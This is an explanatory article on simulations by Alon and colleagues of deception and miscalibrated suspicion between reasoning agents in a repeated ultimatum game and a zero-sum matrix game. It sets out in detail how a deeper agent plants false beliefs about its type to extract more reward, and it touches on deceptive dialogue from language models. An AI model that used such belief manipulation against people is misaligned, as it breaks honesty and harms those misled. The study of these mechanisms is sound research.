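# Deception and miscalibrated suspicion between learning agents in repeated bargaining

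## The repeated ultimatum game and its hidden types

Game theory, cognitive science and artificial intelligence all study deception in repeated bargaining. Two agents divide something of value over several rounds, and one or both have a private characteristic, such as the least they would accept, that the other has to guess from their behaviour. Because behaviour is the only evidence, an agent can profit by acting in a way that misleads the other. A partner who knows this has reason to be suspicious, but suspicion also has a drawback, since honest partners can look like deceivers.

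Suppose two people have to split $100 a dozen times, and the same person always makes the proposal. The first proposal gives the other person $10. The proposer may be greedy, and will offer more only under pressure. The proposer may be indifferent, picking numbers at random, and could as easily have offered $60. Or the proposer may be greedy and pretending to be indifferent. Whether it is worth refusing the $10 depends on the motive. A refusal will push a greedy proposer to offer more, but it won't affect an indifferent proposer's next offer, so the other person just loses $10. A greedy proposer who passes for indifferent therefore avoids the pressure to offer more.

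Nitay Alon, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, has studied this problem in simulation with Lion Schulz, Joseph Barnby, Jeffrey Rosenschein, Peter Dayan and others. In *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon (2026) summarises their findings that agents that model each other's minds come to manipulate each other, and that too much of this modelling produces something like paranoia. The simulated agents' only goal is reward, and deception is not rewarded in itself, so any deception must arise as a means of getting reward.

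### Rules and payoffs

Most of these simulations use the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, it gets that share and the sender keeps the rest; if it refuses, both get nothing for that round.

In a single round, a receiver who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a sender who knows this should make the smallest one. In laboratory experiments, however, most senders offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and receivers turn down offers below 20 per cent. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) describe this pattern as robust across countries and incentives. When the game is repeated, even a receiver with no sense of fairness has a reason to refuse, because a refusal now may bring a better offer later.

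Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, gave each agent a threshold, which stands for the least it is willing to receive. When the receiver accepts, the payoffs are:

- sender: 1 − offer − sender's threshold
- receiver: offer − receiver's threshold

Both players score zero if the receiver refuses. If the receiver accepts an offer of 0.4, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 scores 0.5, while a sender with a threshold of 0.5 scores only 0.1. A receiver with a threshold of 0 scores the full 0.4, but one with a threshold of 0.35 scores 0.05 and would do better to refuse any offer under 0.35.

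The four thresholds in the 2024 study leave very different amounts of room for a deal. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 and a receiver with a threshold of 0 can agree on any offer up to 0.9. When the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.35, only offers from 0.35 to 0.5 are acceptable to both. Since offers move in steps of 0.1, that leaves 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the sender gains nothing. Alon and colleagues report similar patterns for other thresholds as long as the two add up to less than 1. Above that sum, no offer could suit both sides.

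### The hidden types

The receiver does not know which of three senders it faces. The simplest is a random sender, which draws each offer uniformly from the whole range and ignores refusals. The other two are the threshold senders, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

A threshold sender keeps a lower and an upper bound on the offers it will consider, initially 0 and 1. When the receiver refuses an offer, that offer becomes the lower bound. When the receiver accepts one, the sender treats it as too generous and makes it the upper bound. Between the bounds, the sender favours the offer that leaves it the most money this round, which is always the lowest available. So it opens at or near zero and raises its offer only when the receiver refuses, up to the point where it would have nothing left above its threshold, which is an offer of 0.5 for one of these senders and 0.9 for the other. A receiver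 can exploit this rule or be hurt by it, because once the receiver has accepted 0.3, the sender will never again offer more than 0.3.

Receivers have hidden types too, since a sender cannot see whether the receiver's threshold is 0 or 0.35. In game theory, an agent's type usually covers everything private that affects its decisions, including its beliefs. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) splits the type into a persona, which stays the same throughout the game, and beliefs, which change. The threshold is part of the persona, which the other side is trying to find out.

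### Inference, noise and planning

The receiver in these simulations infers the sender's type using Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior, a probability for each type before any offer. After each offer, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type would have made that offer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior is one third for each of the three senders and the first offer is 0. A random sender makes that offer one time in eleven, while a threshold sender with little noise makes it almost every time. The probability of the random sender falls from 33 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the remaining 96 per cent is split evenly between the two threshold senders, because both open in the same way. Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

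How much an offer reveals depends on how reliably agents do what is best for them. The simulations use a softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(value ÷ temperature). Higher temperatures make choices more random. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another, an agent with a temperature of 0.1 picks the better one about 2.7 times as often. At 0.01 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and at 1.0 the agent picks the two almost equally often. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) uses the same rule for human players, on the grounds that it describes the choices of people and other animals well. Each agent knows its partner's temperature, so it knows how far to discount an odd offer as a mistake.

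Agents then plan by valuing each action at its payoff in this round plus what they expect to earn in later rounds, given how the action will change the partner's behaviour. The 2024 study discounts each later round by a factor of 0.99, so a unit in round 12 still counts for about 0.9 of a unit in round 1. The simplest receiver can work through the tree of future offers and replies directly. For more complex agents the tree is too large, so they use a sampling method that Hula and colleagues developed for a ten-round trust game, in which earlier work had managed to look only two steps ahead.

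The settings vary between studies, the first of which is *Between prudence and paranoia*, a 2023 workshop paper by Alon, Schulz and colleagues. All three versions of the game include the random sender and the threshold senders at 0.1 and 0.5.

| Study | Rounds | Temperature | Receiver's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Alon and colleagues, 2024 | 12 | 0.01, with a further test at 1.0 | 0 or 0.35 |
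| Alon and colleagues, 2026 | 12 | 0.1 | none |

The repeated ultimatum game is modeled here as an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process describes a single agent acting in a world whose true state it cannot see. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected long-run reward. Other agents can enter such a model only as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) includes them in the state, so the unknowns include the other agent's preferences and beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent. No agent can directly observe or change another's beliefs, which change only in response to observations. An agent can therefore deceive another only through actions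 the other observes. The ultimatum game is a simple case of the framework because both players see every offer and reply, and the partner is the only unknown.

### Depths of mentalising

Theory of mind is the capacity to reason about what others want, know or intend. It can be recursive, as when I think about what you think I think. The number of layers is usually called *depth of mentalising*, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) treats it as the main characteristic of theory of mind. In the simulations, an agent at depth k treats its partner as having depth k−1. Depths start at −1, with odd depths for senders and even depths for receivers.

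An agent at depth −1 has no model of its partner. The random sender and the threshold senders are both at this depth. A threshold sender responds to refusals, but only mechanically. It cannot represent the possibility that a receiver who refuses 0.3 would have been content with it and is holding out for more.

The depth-0 receiver models the sender as one of the depth −1 types and tries to infer which. It can predict how each type would respond to a refusal and plan accordingly. But it cannot represent a sender that has beliefs about the receiver, so it attributes every offer to either a random sender or a threshold sender following its rule.

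A depth-1 sender models a depth-0 receiver. It is uncertain about the receiver's threshold, but it can compute the receiver's beliefs exactly because the prior is common knowledge and both sides see every action. It can then work out what the receiver would believe after an offer of 0.3 and how the receiver would act on that belief. It does not model a receiver that has anticipated this reasoning.

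The depth-2 receiver anticipates this by modelling the sender as a depth-1 agent that may be managing the receiver's beliefs. It also considers that the sender may be random, since a depth-1 sender might imitate a random one. It cannot model a depth-3 sender. It also never considers that its partner might be a plain threshold sender, even though it simulates one within its model of what the sender thinks the receiver thinks.

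These two blind spots have different causes. An agent cannot model opponents that reason more deeply than it does, and the reason is logical. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that an agent able to predict every opponent would have to model the opponent's model of itself without end, which leads to the same trouble with self-reference as Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They cut the recursion off at a finite level to make it computable, but with M models at each level, an agent at level l still has to solve on the order of M to the power l separate planning problems. The failure to account for all shallower opponents is a modelling choice, as Alon and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an agent could spread its belief over all the depths below its own, which would take more computation. Results about deep agents that misjudge simple ones depend on that choice in a way that results about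 shallow agents and deep deceivers do not.

### In what sense the agents learn

The agents in these studies learn about a partner during a single game. Before the first round they have the possible types, the prior probability of each, the temperature, and a complete model of how each type would behave. In the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues state that the receiver knows the set of types and is unsure only which one it is facing. Over the 12 rounds the agent updates the probabilities and replans with them, but its method of inference and planning stays the same.

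Learning a policy from reward is a different process. An agent that learns by trial and error plays many games, and the actions that brought more reward become more frequent. It may start with no concept of a partner, and it need never form one. The literature confusingly calls both processes "reinforcement learning", adding "model-based" for agents that plan with a model of their surroundings.

The difference limits what the simulations can establish. A depth-1 sender that deceives has worked out how to do so from an accurate model of its victim, and it can do this in its first game. This is good evidence that deception is the best strategy for an agent with such a model. The simulations don't show whether an agent learning by trial and error would also come to deceive, or whether it would then have anything that could be called a belief about its partner's beliefs.

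### Deception, suspicion and calibration

Deception here means acting to give the other agent a false belief from which one gains. A random sender that happens to open with 0.8 may raise false hopes, but it isn't deceiving, because it has no purpose in doing so. In the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues formalise this idea as four conditions. They also apply the word to a depth-0 receiver that refuses offers to make a threshold sender offer more. But a threshold sender has no beliefs to falsify, so their broader term "manipulation", which means changing another agent's behaviour to one's own advantage, fits that case better.

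An agent is suspicious when it gives its partner's actions less weight as evidence, or interprets them differently, because they may be meant to mislead. Suspicion can be entirely reasonable. For example, depth-1 senders do disguise themselves with random-looking offers, so a depth-2 receiver that sees such offers has reason to withhold judgement. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game between a buyer and a seller in which both deception and suspicion also appear.

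Suspicion is well calibrated when it matches the real chance of deception. Suppose that among all senders who open with 0.3 and then drop to 0.1, one in four is a threshold sender posing as a random one, and the rest really are random. A calibrated receiver who sees that sequence puts the probability of deception at 25 per cent. A receiver who puts it at 70 per cent is too suspicious, and one who puts it at zero is too trusting. The depth-0 receiver always puts it at zero, however common deceivers are, because its list of possible partners doesn't include them. These agents always apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they become too suspicious or too trusting when the partner they face is missing from the list they consider.

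An agent that reasons too deeply can over-mentalise, which means attributing a simple partner's actions to deeper strategic reasoning than the partner uses. Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who fails to return a wave in the street. The friend simply did not see you. Reasoning one step deeper, you suppose that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you. A step beyond that, you suppose that the friend followed you there to upset you by ignoring you. All three explanations fit the missing wave equally well. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, therefore treat choosing the depth as a separate task that comes before any reasoning about what the other person thinks. The agents in the ultimatum game never face that task because the experimenter fixes their depth in advance. A receiver with the wrong depth for its partner keeps it for all 12 rounds.

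## How a receiver infers the sender's type and bargains by refusing

The simplest pairing in these simulations is a depth-0 receiver with a sender that has no model of its partner. The receiver infers from the offers whether the sender is random or has a threshold, and decides whether refusing is worth the money it costs. It does well against these senders. A depth-1 sender plans against this receiver, so the receiver's habits also affect how more sophisticated agents behave.

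### How a threshold sender's offers move

A refused offer becomes the threshold sender's lower bound, and an accepted offer becomes its upper bound. In the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues exclude the lower bound from the next offers, so the sender cannot repeat an offer the receiver has just refused. The 2024 formula includes the lower bound, so, read literally, it would make a sender that prefers the lowest offer repeat 0 for the whole game. The climbing offers in both studies fit the 2026 rule, except that the opening offer can be 0.

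Here are five rounds with a sender that makes almost no mistakes:

| Round | Offers the sender considers | Offer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 4 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 | accept |
| 5 | only 0.3 | 0.3 | accept |

Each refusal raises the next offer by 0.1. The offers stop rising once the receiver accepts 0.3 in round 4, because the lower bound is now 0.2 and the upper bound 0.3, so 0.3 is the only possible offer for the rest of the game. If the receiver had refused 0.3, the offer in round 5 would have been 0.4. A receiver that accepted the opening offer of 0 would earn nothing in all 12 rounds, because the upper bound would drop to 0.

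Accepting can also make the offers fall. Suppose the sender opens with 0.4 by mistake and the receiver accepts. Because the receiver hasn't refused anything, the sender drops to the lowest offer in its range. The receiver can raise the offers again by refusing, but never above 0.4.

If the receiver keeps refusing, the sender raises its offers until it reaches its limit. The sender cannot leave the game, so it keeps making that last offer whatever the receiver does.

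### Working back from an offer to a type

In the 2024 study, Alon and colleagues class the receiver's use of Bayes' rule as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives every candidate type a probability instead of picking one. To apply the rule, the receiver needs to know how likely each type is to make each offer. For the random sender the answer is always 1/11, or 0.0909. For a threshold sender, the receiver runs the sender's own decision rule. An accepted offer *a* is worth 1 − *a* − threshold to the sender, so at temperature *T* the softmax rule gives

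P(*a*) = exp((1 − *a* − threshold)/*T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all 11 offers

Every term, above and below the division sign, contains the factor exp((1 − threshold)/*T*). It cancels, leaving

P(*a*) = exp(−*a*/*T*) ÷ [1 + exp(−0.1/*T*) + exp(−0.2/*T*) + … + exp(−1/*T*)]

A sender's threshold, the share of the money it aims to keep, does not affect how strongly it prefers low offers. Giving away another 0.1 costs the sender 0.1 whether its threshold is a tenth or a half. Both threshold senders therefore open in the same way, and the receiver cannot tell them apart from the first offer.

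Now suppose the first offer is 0.4 and the temperature is 0.1. For a threshold sender, the top of the fraction is exp(−4), or 0.0183, and the sum below is 1.582. The probability of the offer is 0.0183 ÷ 1.582 = 0.0116. The three priors are equal, so they cancel too:

P(random) = 0.0909 ÷ (0.0909 + 0.0116 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.80

The two threshold senders share the remaining 0.20 equally. A random sender is almost eight times as likely as either threshold sender to open with 0.4, but because there are two threshold senders, the odds that the sender is random are about four to one.

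At a temperature of 0.01, the top of the fraction is exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the sum is almost 1. A threshold sender would almost never make this offer, so the probability that the sender is random is almost 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the fraction is 0.670 ÷ 7.01 = 0.0956, slightly more than the random sender's 0.0909. The probability that the sender is random is then 0.0909 ÷ (0.0909 + 0.0956 + 0.0956), or about 0.32, just below its starting value of one third.

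The same calculation for other first offers gives these probabilities that the sender is random:

| First offer | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | almost 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | almost 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | almost 1 | 0.999 | 0.46 |

An offer only one step above zero convinces the receiver that the sender is random at the lowest temperature, while even an offer of all the money leaves it unsure at the highest. The receiver's confidence in the first column depends on knowing the sender's temperature. If the sender were noisier than the receiver supposed, the receiver would mistake an occasional slip by a threshold sender for firm proof of randomness.

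Later offers carry more information because the receiver sees every reply and can work out the sender's bounds. If a sender with little noise offers 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn and is refused each time, the probability that it is random falls to about 4 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, then 0.04 per cent. An offer outside the bounds proves that the sender is random, since a threshold sender never goes below an offer that the receiver has refused.

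The receiver cannot tell the two threshold senders apart while they make the same rising offers. Their offers differ only if the receiver refuses 0.5, after which one sender repeats 0.5 and the other offers 0.6.

### When refusing pays

The receiver plans its replies using expectimax. This method averages over the offers each type of sender might make next, weighted by the receiver's current beliefs, and assumes the receiver will choose its best reply to each offer.

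Against a random sender, refusing only loses the current offer, so the receiver does best by accepting anything above its own threshold. A receiver with a threshold of 0 accepts everything and averages 0.5 a round.

Against a threshold sender, a receiver that refuses an offer forfeits it but raises the later ones. Ignoring the small discount, a receiver with a threshold of 0 that holds out for 0.4 receives that amount in eight rounds, for a total of 3.2. Holding out for 0.5 yields 3.5 over seven rounds, and holding out for 0.6 yields 3.6 over six.

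The last figure is the highest, but only one of the two threshold senders will ever offer 0.6, and the receiver cannot find out which one it faces without refusing 0.5. If it refuses, it has an even chance of ending with 3.6 or with 0.5 × 6 = 3.0. The average is 3.3, less than the 3.5 it gets by accepting 0.5, so it accepts.

A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 does better by refusing the same offer. Accepting 0.5 gives it only 0.15 per round, or 1.05 over the seven rounds that remain. If it refuses and the sender turns out to have the lower threshold, it can hold out for 0.8 and score 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. Otherwise it goes back to 0.5 and scores 0.9. Refusing therefore scores 1.35 on average. A receiver with a higher threshold bargains harder because it loses less by each refusal.

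In the first preprint of the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues note that the moment when the receiver switches from refusing to accepting also depends on the number of rounds. By the same arithmetic, a receiver with a threshold of 0 would accept 0.3 in a 6-round game but refuse 0.5 and try for more in a 24-round game.

Refusing can be worthwhile even when the sender is probably random. After an opening offer of 0.4 at temperature 0.1, the receiver puts the probability of a random sender at 0.80. If the sender is random, refusing loses 0.4. If the sender has a threshold, refusing secures offers of at least 0.5 for the other 11 rounds, worth 5.5 in total, while accepting caps the offers at 0.4 and brings in about 3.6. Refusing therefore gains 1.9 against a threshold sender. Weighted by the probabilities, the expected gain is 0.38 and the expected loss is 0.32, so refusing is slightly better.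 At temperature 0.01, the receiver is practically certain that the sender is random, so it should accept.

### What the simulations found

The 2024 results agree closely with these calculations. Alon and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times with different random seeds and averaged the outcomes. At a temperature of 0.01, the first offer was usually enough to distinguish a random sender from a threshold sender. The receiver needed two rounds on average to identify a random sender. One round is not always enough because a random sender opens with 0 one time in eleven, and that offer looks exactly like a threshold sender's.

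The two threshold senders behaved alike for the six rounds it takes to climb from 0 to 0.5. After that, they differed only in the highest offer they would make. The receiver with a threshold of 0 settled at 0.5, and the receiver with a threshold of 0.35 held out for more.

In the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues illustrate the pairing with a single run at a temperature of 0.1. The threshold senders' first offers were close to 0, with some noise, and the receiver refused until the offers stopped rising. It accepted what the random sender offered. More generally, they say the receiver stops refusing when the sender reaches its limit or when the offers are good enough given the rounds left.

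Noise prevents most of this. When the 2024 study raised the temperature to 1.0, the receiver could barely identify the sender, even though every sender's type was on its list. Under the formula, a threshold sender at that temperature opens with 0 only about 14 per cent of the time and offers the entire sum about 5 per cent of the time, so its offers are nearly as scattered as a random sender's. A depth-2 receiver interprets the same noise differently.

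The low-noise results check the receiver's reasoning under favourable conditions. The receiver starts with an accurate model of every sender, so failure would be surprising. The results also show how much a threshold sender loses by being recognised. Once the receiver pushes a sender with a threshold of 0.5 up to an offer of 0.5, that sender scores nothing for the rest of the game. It would do much better if the receiver mistook it for a random sender and accepted its low offers.

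### Why the receiver can stay wrong

A random sender produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, (1/11)¹², whether the sequence is twelve offers of 0.1 or a particular mix of high and low offers. A person might find the identical offers suspicious, but the receiver only compares how well each type on its list predicts the offers and doesn't separately test whether they look random. Therefore, no sequence of offers can contradict the random explanation, which becomes less likely only when a threshold sender predicts the offers better.

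The receiver's belief that the sender is random may not weaken fast enough to change before the game ends. A threshold sender makes a given offer with a probability of at most 1, compared with 1/11 for a random sender, so one offer can shift the odds towards a threshold sender by a factor of at most 11. After an opening offer of 0.4 at temperature 0.01, the odds in favour of a random sender are about 10¹⁶ to 1. The remaining 11 offers can reduce those odds by a factor of at most 11¹¹, or about 3 × 10¹¹, so the receiver will believe that the sender is random until the game ends.

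At temperature 0.1 the odds after the same opening are only four to one, and a low offer could reverse them. But if the receiver refuses the offer of 0.4 and the next offer is lower, the receiver assigns zero probability to both threshold senders, because neither would make that offer. Under Bayes' rule, no later offer can raise that probability above zero.

The receiver's own policy makes the error harder to correct. Refusing is the best test of whether a sender responds to pressure, but a receiver that believes its sender is random stops refusing. Although its planning accounts for what it might learn from a refusal, it considers a responsive sender so unlikely that it expects almost no benefit from testing for one. It therefore accepts one low offer after another, since each is better than zero. A depth-1 sender can cause this by opening with an offer high enough to look random.

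## How a sender deceives by imitating a random partner

A depth-1 sender has the same preferences as a threshold sender, but it can predict how each offer will change the depth-0 receiver's beliefs and replies. It earns more if the receiver mistakes it for a random sender and accepts its low offers, so it starts by behaving like one.

### The opening offer and the drop

In the 2024 study, Alon and colleagues found that depth-1 senders opened with offers between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas a plain threshold sender opens with 0. At the study's temperature of 0.01, even an opening offer of 0.1 makes the receiver 99.9 per cent sure the sender is random. The depth-1 sender then dropped to the lowest offer the receiver would accept and repeated it.

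That lowest offer is 0.1 for a receiver with a threshold of 0 and 0.4 for one with a threshold of 0.35. The sender doesn't know at first which receiver it has, but the replies soon settle the question. A receiver that believes the sender is random accepts anything above its own threshold, so one that refuses 0.1 must have the higher threshold. (A depth-2 receiver can exploit this inference by refusing on purpose.)

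The table shows how much the sender gains from the disguise against a receiver with a threshold of 0, ignoring noise and discounting. The receiver recognises the plain threshold sender and pushes that sender's offers up to 0.5. The disguised sender opens with 0.4 and then offers 0.1 for the other 11 rounds.

| | Plain threshold sender | Disguised sender |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that end in a deal | 7 | 12 |
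| Money for the receiver | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Money for the sender | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Sender's score if its threshold is 0.1 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Sender's score if its threshold is 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Opening with 0.4 instead of 0.1 costs the sender 0.3 once, but it avoids five rounds of refusals in which neither player would have earned anything. This is why the sender gains 7 units of money while the receiver loses only 2.

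### Why later offers do not correct the belief

A random sender is as likely to make eleven identical low offers as any other sequence of eleven. These offers would therefore expose the disguised sender to the receiver only if a threshold sender were much more likely than a random one to make them.

Once the receiver accepts an offer of 0.1, a threshold sender tries 0. At a temperature of 0.01, a random sender is therefore about 2,000 times as likely as a threshold sender to offer 0.1 again. Each repeated offer makes the receiver more confident in its mistaken belief that the sender is random.

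The disguise is weaker at the 2026 study's temperature of 0.1. A threshold sender choosing between 0 and 0.1 would repeat 0.1 about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random sender, so each repetition is evidence that the sender is not random. Even so, Alon and colleagues report that the receiver considered the random sender more likely throughout all 12 rounds. A sender could protect its disguise by varying its offers. For example, it could slightly raise an offer that the receiver has just accepted. A threshold sender never does this, so a single rise would rule out both threshold types for the rest of the game.

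At a temperature of 1.0, which the 2024 study also tested, the receiver still mistook the depth-1 sender for a random one but was less certain.

### How much the sender keeps

In the 2026 study, Alon and colleagues compared what the receiver earned with what it expected to earn given its beliefs. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept about 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept about 70 per cent more. A receiver that is sure its partner is random expects an even split on average. If that is the baseline, the two senders kept about 0.70 and 0.85 of each unit, respectively.

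The sender with the lower threshold can give away more and still profit, but it doesn't use that advantage to bargain harder, probably because the receiver's choices are noisy. At a temperature of 0.1, a receiver that believes its partner is random accepts an offer of 0.1 about 73 per cent of the time and an offer of 0.2 about 88 per cent of the time. The low-threshold sender would lose a large profit if refused, so it does better with the safer offer, averaging 0.62 with 0.2 and 0.58 with 0.1. The high-threshold sender would lose less and does better with the lower offer, averaging 0.29 instead of 0.26.

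These figures measure how far the receiver's reward falls short of what it expected, and this shortfall is larger than the harm the deception does. In the table's example, the receiver expects about 6 units over the game and gets 1.5, a shortfall of 4.5. But it would have got only 3.5 from a threshold sender it had recognised, so by that standard the deception reduces its reward by 2 units. The other 2.5 units of the shortfall were never available from a greedy sender.

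### Shaping a partner through its beliefs

An offer affects the sender's reward immediately, through the money it gives away, and later, through the receiver's behaviour. Alon and colleagues write the later effect as a product of three terms:

∂V/∂s = ∂V/∂r × ∂r/∂b × ∂b/∂s

Here *s* is the sender's current policy, *b* is the receiver's belief in the next round, *r* is the receiver's policy in that round, and *V* is the sender's future reward. From right to left, the derivatives describe how the sender's action changes the receiver's belief, how that belief changes the receiver's policy, and how that policy changes what the sender earns. After an opening offer of 0.4, the receiver believes the sender is random, stops refusing, and lets the sender keep 0.9 of each unit from then on. The sender doesn't have to calculate these derivatives, because simulating the remaining rounds captures the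 same effects.

If any of the three terms is zero, the sender gains nothing from deception. For example, the sender has no reason to disguise itself if the receiver accepts every offer whatever it believes, or if the receiver's beliefs never change.

Agents that learn policies by trial and error can influence each other in a related way, known as opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA for this purpose. An ordinary learner adjusts the parameters of its policy to earn more against its opponent's present policy. A LOLA agent instead aims to maximise

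V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. The agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change that step. Foerster and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move.

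LOLA changes the partner's learned policy, and the partner carries the change into later games. The depth-1 sender instead gives the receiver misleading evidence without changing how the receiver reasons, so the deception has no lasting effect if the receiver starts a new game with the original prior. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, calls opponent shaping direct manipulation. It calls the sender's method indirect manipulation because the sender targets the victim's perception.

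Both methods can underestimate the opponent. *COLA* (2022) points out that basic LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner that does no shaping itself, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. A depth-1 sender similarly assumes that every receiver has depth 0. Shaping can also require an investment like the sender's generous opening. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents trained to shape others had to encourage cooperation for longer before they could exploit an opponent that initially tended to defect.

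### Four conditions for deception

In the 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues set out four conditions that a policy must meet to count as deceptive:

- Gain: the policy is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy.
- False belief: for some stretch of rounds, the victim considers a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
- Costly behaviour: the false belief leads the victim to act in a way that benefits the deceiver and leaves the victim worse off than if it had seen through the deception.
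- Greater depth: the deceiver has a higher depth of mentalising than the victim, so the victim cannot recognise the behaviour as deceptive.

The depth-1 sender meets all four conditions. It earns more by imitating a random partner than by bargaining honestly, the receiver believes the sender is random, this belief leads the receiver to stop refusing low offers, and a depth-0 receiver cannot represent a sender that plans such a deception.

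But the false-belief condition is easy to meet. A depth-0 receiver has no depth-1 sender on its list, so it is always wrong about such a sender's full type, even if the sender is honest. Alon and colleagues therefore also state the condition for the persona alone, which here means the sender's threshold or its randomness. But a tie still satisfies the condition. In the opening rounds with a plain threshold sender, the receiver considers the two thresholds equally likely, so the sender meets the condition without deceiving anyone, and the other conditions have to exclude this case.

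Alon and colleagues also call strategic refusal by a depth-0 receiver deception. It meets the conditions of gain and greater depth but not the condition of false belief, because a threshold sender assigns no probabilities to types. They put "false-beliefs" and "mind" in quotation marks when they apply the terms to this sender.

Strategic refusal is better described as manipulation than as deception. The appendix to the 2026 paper gives the example of someone who manipulates a vending machine by lowering a coin into it on a rod, taking the can and pulling the coin back out. Alon and colleagues define deception as manipulation that works by planting false beliefs, so strategic refusal, like the coin trick, would be manipulation but not deception. There is some case for calling it deception, because the threshold sender's bounds work a little like an estimate of what the receiver will accept.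 If a receiver that would have accepted 0.1 refuses 0.3, the lower bound moves well above the receiver's true minimum, and an observer could call the bound mistaken, though on that reading one could also deceive a thermostat by holding a match to it.

Older definitions of deception also depend on the victim's beliefs. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews a family of definitions that goes back to the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan. In these definitions, the deceiver says or withholds something and thereby causes the listener to acquire a belief or keep one it would otherwise have lost. Strategic refusal has neither effect on a threshold sender's beliefs.

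### A game with two payoff matrices

Alon and colleagues also tested deception in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A random draw selects one of two payoff matrices for all 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player may know which matrix is in use, but the column player never does. Neither player learns its payoffs until the end, so the column player's only evidence about the matrix is the row player's choices.

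The table gives the row player's payoffs. The column player receives the same amounts with the opposite sign.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. In matrix 1, the top row has an average payoff of 2 and the bottom row 0.67, so the row player chooses the top row. In matrix 2, it chooses the bottom row for the same reason. A depth-0 column player can therefore infer the matrix from the row played and choose the column that gives both players zero, which is the middle one in matrix 1 and the left one in matrix 2.

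A depth-1 row player exploits this inference. In matrix 1, it first plays the bottom row, as an honest player would in matrix 2. The column player concludes that they are playing matrix 2 and chooses the left column, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4. On average, the row player finished 7 points ahead per round, out of a possible 8. Unlike the generous opening in the ultimatum game, the misleading move does not directly reduce the deceiver's payoff. The two rows give the same payoffs except in the right column, and the row player correctly predicts that a depth-0 opponent will not choose that column.

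A depth-2 column player expects the row player to mislead, so when it sees the bottom row it infers matrix 1, picks the right column and wins 2 points a round. The depth-1 row player cannot model an opponent that sees through its deception. Unless it has the anomaly detector that Alon and colleagues later add, it dismisses these choices as noise and keeps losing. It could avoid these losses by playing honestly, because the row that suits the true matrix never gives it less than 0 points.

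### Whether a deceiver needs greater depth

The model guarantees that the deceiver in all these examples has a greater depth than its victim. An agent can plan around its partner's beliefs only if it models the partner. It always models the partner as one level shallower than itself, so when it is right about this, the deceiver is deeper. The simulations therefore can't show whether agents of equal depth could deceive each other. In the 2024 version of the paper, Alon and colleagues defined deception only by gain, false belief and costly behaviour, and treated the victim's inability to detect deception as a reason why it succeeds.

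In other models, the victim is also naive by design. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), for example, models a listener who assigns a fixed high probability to the truth of anything the speaker states.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) takes a rival approach that has no depth condition. It represents the players' choices and their effects in a structural causal game, a diagram of which variables influence which, and defines belief, intention and deception by how agents behave. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer do worse by choosing a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed. By this definition, the depth-1 sender intends the receiver's later acceptances, because it would have no reason to open with 0.4 if the receiver were certain to accept low offers anyway.

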